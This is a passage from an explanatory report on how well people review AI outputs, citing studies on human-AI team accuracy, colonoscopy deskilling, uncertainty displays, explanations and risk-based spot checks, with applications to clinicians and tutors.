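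The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone, and 0.46 standard deviations better than the people. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

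One study they cite, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, errors fell from 27 to 10 in every 100, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. In the hotel review task, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, by about four in every 100. The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, so the difference came from s and h.

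Most of the experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. People and AI together did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. On those tasks, they outperformed the better of the two working alone by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. An AI that drafts a message for a tutor might therefore work better with a person than one that recommends a diagnosis.

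The search for studies ended in June 2023, before most trials of language models with clinicians. Later clinical evidence seems to fit the same pattern. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. The favourable meta-analyses from 2026 that Bokov and colleagues cite compare clinicians with and without a language model. This comparison shows what the AI adds to the clinician, but measuring what the clinician adds to the AI also requires results for the AI alone.

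Distrust of algorithms is one possible reason. According to the same magazine, about three-quarters of studies found that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Expertise can therefore raise both s and h, because an experienced doctor recognises more of the AI's mistakes but may also be more confident about rejecting a correct answer.

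### Do reviewers lose their skills?

If professionals get used to an AI doing part of their work, their own skills may decline over time. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

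The study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI regularly, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates, which surprised the researchers. They took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are vulnerable, but regression toward the mean would produce the same pattern.

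A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
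| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse at finding polyps after using AI than before. But the interval for experienced doctors ranged from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so a moderate loss is still possible. Every doctor went through the three phases in the same order, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely but does not rule out one after longer use.

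Neither study measured whether doctors correct the AI's mistakes. Still, a doctor who searches less thoroughly without AI would probably also miss more of the growths that the AI overlooks. If this lowered s from 0.6 to 0.4 in the earlier example, where the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the error rate after review would rise from 8.5% to 10.5%, above the 10% rate without review.

### Which remedies help reviewers?

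Reviewers who form their own opinion first are less likely to copy the AI's mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before judging for themselves. But people who have committed to an answer may also reject good advice, as veterinary radiologists did in a study by Fogliato and colleagues. Answering first can therefore raise h as well as s, and it makes most sense when the reviewer is about as accurate as the AI or has information it lacks.

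One promising study suggests that doctors do better with AI recommendations when they can see how uncertain each one is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light's colour reflected the average rating that three language models from different families had given the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

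Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The ratings in the newer trial came from other models, which may be better at spotting a mistake than the model that made it. But planted errors may be easier for software to detect than natural ones, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make a doctor less careful. The overall score also combines the effects on s and h, and the trial tested the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together.

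Explanations have done less well. They help only if reviewers can use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, but this recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to biased predictions, a gain that could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. Bokov and colleagues cite another study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

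The 44 doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with the planted errors, so training alone is not enough. But all of them were trained, so the trial can't show how they would have done without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work suggests language models help doctors more when doctors learn how to use them. Practice with known errors and immediate feedback would be worth testing, because it would show reviewers which mistakes they tend to miss and which right answers they tend to change.

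### Checking some outputs instead of all

When reviewing every output would add more errors than it removes, reviewing fewer can give a better result. In the example where the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, reviewing all 1,000 renewals adds a net 37 errors. Reviewing a random sample of 100 would add about four, and would still provide an estimate of the AI's error rate if the reviewers are accurate enough.

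Reviewing a sample chosen by risk can also improve the result directly. Suppose that software flags 100 of the 1,000 renewals, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. A doctor with the same s and h as before reviews only the flagged renewals, corrects nine errors and introduces about four. Total errors fall from 20 to about 15, whereas reviewing all 1,000 renewals would raise them to 57. Review helps here because the error rate among the flagged renewals is 15%, well above the 7.7% threshold. This depends on having a useful flag, and AMIE's own confidence, for example, would not have been useful.

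The Swedish mammography trial also used risk scores to direct human attention, but at least one person still read every image, so the trial is not evidence for leaving low-risk cases unreviewed. Utah's planned spot checks would leave some prescription renewals unreviewed. A fair test of that approach would randomly assign renewals to full review or spot checks and compare what happens to patients.

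### Tutors and teachers

The large tutoring trials don't provide comparable values of s and h. The LearnLM trial can't show how many errors the tutors missed, and the Tutor CoPilot trial can't show how many bad suggestions its tutors rejected. Vaccaro and colleagues included experiments with students, but a student's performance on a task is a poor guide to how well a teacher reviews an AI's work.

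Some of the clinical findings probably apply to teaching. A tutor who has just read 20 good drafts may overlook a mistake in the next one, just as the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions after ten correct ones. But school maths is easier to check than a difficult diagnosis, so s for factual errors could be high. Tutors might also improve, since some who worked with LearnLM said they learned new ways of teaching from it.

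Defining s and h is harder for choices about how to teach, because it is often unclear whether an edit helped, as when the LearnLM tutors let students move on. For clear mistakes, a trial could measure s by planting some in the drafts, such as accepting 2x + 3 as the expansion of 2(x + 3). It could measure h by checking the tutors' edits to sound drafts. To judge the other edits, researchers could randomly send students either the original or the edited draft, then test the students later without help.
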